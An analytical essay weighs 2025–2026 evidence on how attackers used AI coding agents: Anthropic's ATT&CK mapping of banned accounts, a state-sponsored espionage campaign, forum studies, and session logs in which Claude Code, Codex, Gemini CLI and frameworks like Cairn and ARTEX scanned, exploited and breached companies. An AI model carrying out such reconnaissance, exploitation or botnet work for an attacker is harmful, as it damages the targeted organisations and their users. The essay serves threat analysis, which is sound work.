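Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

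Most of the activity was preparation, with 560 accounts using Claude to write malware and only 54 using it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network.

Anthropic, not the users, assigned the technique labels. If someone asks for a program that collects files and avoids antivirus software, an analyst can record two ATT&CK techniques even if the user has never heard of ATT&CK. So the 482 techniques are not evidence that users named any techniques in their prompts, or that naming them would have helped.

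### Why the number of techniques says little about skill

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes the small difference to the fact that AI can now do highly technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

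The way Anthropic chose the accounts may also have narrowed the gap. The 832 accounts are a subset of those it banned, picked because their records had enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. Low-skill users who gave up early are the ones most likely to be missing from this sample. As an invented example, suppose four low-skill actors used 2, 4, 14 and 18 techniques, and four skilled actors used 12, 18, 22 and 28. The averages are 9.5 and 20. If the two accounts with the fewest techniques had too little detail to include, the low-skill average would rise to 16 and the skilled average would stay at 20.

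Skill is uncertain too, because Claude graded it from each user's prompts and use of tools. A novice who copied the name of a professional program from a forum might be graded too high, and an expert who typed short, lazy requests might be graded too low. Such mistakes would make the two groups' averages more alike.

### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave every account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

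| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of the requested harm, and an interface that lets it act automatically |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead to catch cases such as an inexperienced user who produces a working exploit without clear intent to attack. If that user scored 3, 30 and 20 on the three parts, the total would be 53, above the study's average of 46.8. Multiplying the same scores, each as a fraction of its maximum, would give about 5 out of 100.

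They acknowledge that because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, since it has no baseline. A skilled attacker who could have written the same malware unaided can still score highly, and gets extra points for skill.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues report that more low- and mid-skill actors were using Claude in live operations, but they also say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Newer models might also have raised the scores, because the same request can get more points under "vulnerability" when the model is more capable.

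The skill grade correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. AI making up for missing skill would produce a weak correlation, but so would unreliable skill grades.

### Where the highest-risk actors used AI

High- and low-scoring actors used AI for common preparatory work, such as hiding malicious code, at about the same rate. But after breaking in, the highest-scoring actors were three to five times as likely as the whole group to use AI for certain hands-on techniques, including collecting stored passwords and working through remote login services. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4.

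This pattern partly results from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues say they give lateral movement and similar activities the highest risk weight, so people who did them would tend to score higher.

About 80% of the actors used Claude Code, but the type of software made no detectable difference to their scores. Those who used only the chat interface scored similarly to those who used only agents. In RAND's results, by contrast, 2026 agents completed attack chains that almost nobody had finished with a 2025 chatbot. The two findings are compatible because RAND counted completed attacks, which Anthropic's score doesn't count.

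### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Guru and colleagues think that the stage at which people use AI will soon stop distinguishing the most dangerous actors from the rest, because more people are using AI for the later stages. They expect the scaffolding that links the stages to matter more. Their main example is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

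The group behind it received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk actors. It had connected Claude Code to open-source security programs and let the agent carry out an attack in stages, using what it found at each stage to decide what to do next. People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

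MSSP Alert's *Google*, a news article on hackers' use of AI, gives more of Anthropic's figures. The group targeted about 30 companies and succeeded in a few cases. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt.

A list of the 30 techniques would not have given a novice the same ability. The group had to choose the programs, connect them to the model and decide when to intervene, which puts this campaign at the toolkit level of help. The campaign was unusual because an agent linked the stages by itself. ATT&CK has no label for this, so an evaluator who used the catalogue as a checklist could miss it.

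Guru and colleagues warn that existing ways of assessing attackers will fail "when low-skill actors can build, command, and operate expert-level harnesses". The campaign isn't evidence that this has happened, because a state-sponsored group ran it.

### What people on cybercrime forums reported

Evidence from cybercrime forums suggests that AI has helped low-skill users much less. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how forum members talked about AI from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. They published the study in March 2026 and later added data up to 10 July.

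A search of a collection of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 97,895 discussion threads. A computer model sorted these into topics, and two researchers analysed 3,203 threads by theme. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. About 80% of the threads it selected were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong category, so the researchers didn't use its categories as results.

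Forum members mostly described AI as a time-saver for people who could already program. One explained that without a basic understanding of code, you can't tell which part is broken and will struggle even to ask the model to fix it. Knowing a tool's name wouldn't solve that problem. Hughes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own trouble with the language model. They felt it "can largely only give you what you already know to ask for", and they add that the cybercriminals had found the same.

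The study also suggests ready-made attack scripts as a baseline for this group. People on these forums can buy such scripts, or get older ones free, and the low-skill users found AI coding tools of little use by comparison. For someone who already has a working script, the uplift from AI could be much smaller than in trials that compare it with internet search.

Hughes and colleagues studied public forums and found no serious malware or tools for sale that incorporated language models. They argue that if AI were really helping people to attack, a market for such tools would have appeared, as it has for earlier inventions. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the study misses private groups, and people with a profitable method may prefer not to discuss it.

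In the newer data, forum members adopted Claude widely from January 2026, mainly for ordinary programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. AI "skills" were in heavy demand, and members both requested and advertised them. If these are skill files, low-skill users may increasingly be able to buy written procedures instead of working them out.

Anthropic and the forum researchers could both be right, because they observed different people. Anthropic's sample consists of users who did enough with Claude to get banned and leave a detailed record. The forums also include people who tried AI, failed and complained about it. Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical about the espionage campaign, and cite a rebuttal that points to the campaign's high failure rate.

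### A low-skill attacker with coding agents

The clearest case of a low-skill attacker dates from just before July 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the research group OALABS analyzed more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker had copied the agents onto someone else's server, whose owner found them and passed the files to OALABS.

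The attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this". Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The sessions document breaches of at least 14 companies but don't show that he made any money.

This is good evidence that a user can succeed without naming tools. He did use one professional term, "recon" (short for reconnaissance), but a word for one stage gives far less detail than a list of programs or an ordered workflow.

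The user's lack of skill is inferred from his prompts and mistakes. He once asked Claude to edit a CV containing his full name, but people can be careless about their identity and still know how to attack a computer. Short prompts are also ambiguous, since an expert might write them after learning that the agent needs nothing more.

A second set of logs covers a man known as "bandcampro", who ran his attacks through Gemini CLI, Google's general-purpose agent. According to The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026), the security firm Trend Micro analysed 200 of his sessions from March and April and published the results in July. He controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. When he moved them to a new control server, the agent did all the debugging and finished in six minutes. It also suggested improvements 59 times without being asked.

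He already had a control system before the move, so the logs are better evidence that AI saved him time than that it let him do something new. They also don't show how skilled he was. Three text files, about 5 kilobytes in total, held everything an agent needed to rebuild the system. This is the most relevant detail for other users, because a less skilled person who obtained those files would get written procedures.

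### Ready-made attack frameworks in late 2026

By autumn, attackers were using agents built specifically for security work. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reports that one hacker used Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, to break into the websites of more than 100 companies in a campaign that began on 25 September. The security firm NorForge discovered this by searching the internet for copies of Cairn that their owners had left exposed.

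The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long but outlined his preferred tactics. This is the closest any of these attackers is known to have come to naming methods in a prompt. Nobody can tell how much the tactics helped, because there was no similar campaign without them to compare. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites, and roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded. Each success cost about $50 in model fees.

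The hacker's skill is unknown. The researcher's phrase "not script kiddie stuff" referred to a solution the agents had found, not to the person running them.

The FBI made a stronger claim about ARTEX, another open-source framework, which appeared in July 2026. It said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau warned on 13 November that attackers had been using the framework since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

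iAfrica's list of known ARTEX users includes two China-aligned groups, a Chinese-speaking attacker who combined ARTEX with Claude Code, and a South Korean gang, seven of whose members have been arrested. The gang attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Some of its members might have little skill, but the list doesn't describe their abilities.

Google's findings are similar. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that financially motivated attackers and suspected Chinese espionage groups have experimented with these frameworks. Google found that the frameworks can exploit simple flaws and adapt to what they find, but they sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier to detect.

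An AI-written exploit also may not work. Help Net Security reported that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after developers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October. It doesn't identify who wrote them, but a novice would have had trouble telling them from working ones.

The most extensive set of named tools comes from the security firm Symantec. Its researchers used a decoy AI service to capture an attack agent's instructions, which included about 74 tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. Symantec believes that packaging so many known techniques in one agent lowers the skill an operator needs. But the decoy never ran the tools, and the researchers didn't identify a low-skill user, so the capture shows only that somebody had prepared this help in advance.

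### What session logs can and can't add

Investigators often find attackers who have made mistakes. NorForge found exposed copies of Cairn, and OALABS got its logs because the attacker left them on another person's server. Skilled attackers who hide their activity are less likely to appear in such records, which may therefore exaggerate the share of attackers who are unskilled. Anthropic's sample has a different bias because it includes only people the company caught.

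Session logs are better evidence about tool naming than ATT&CK labels, because they preserve the user's own words. OALABS could check whether the attacker or Claude first named each program, and whether attacks went further when the attacker did. Even if they did, the reason might be that he named programs mainly for targets he already understood.

The logs also can't show what he would have done without the agents. He might have failed to break into any of the 14 companies, or he might have bought a ready-made script and breached some of them anyway. In the second case, the uplift from AI would be less than the full 14 breaches.
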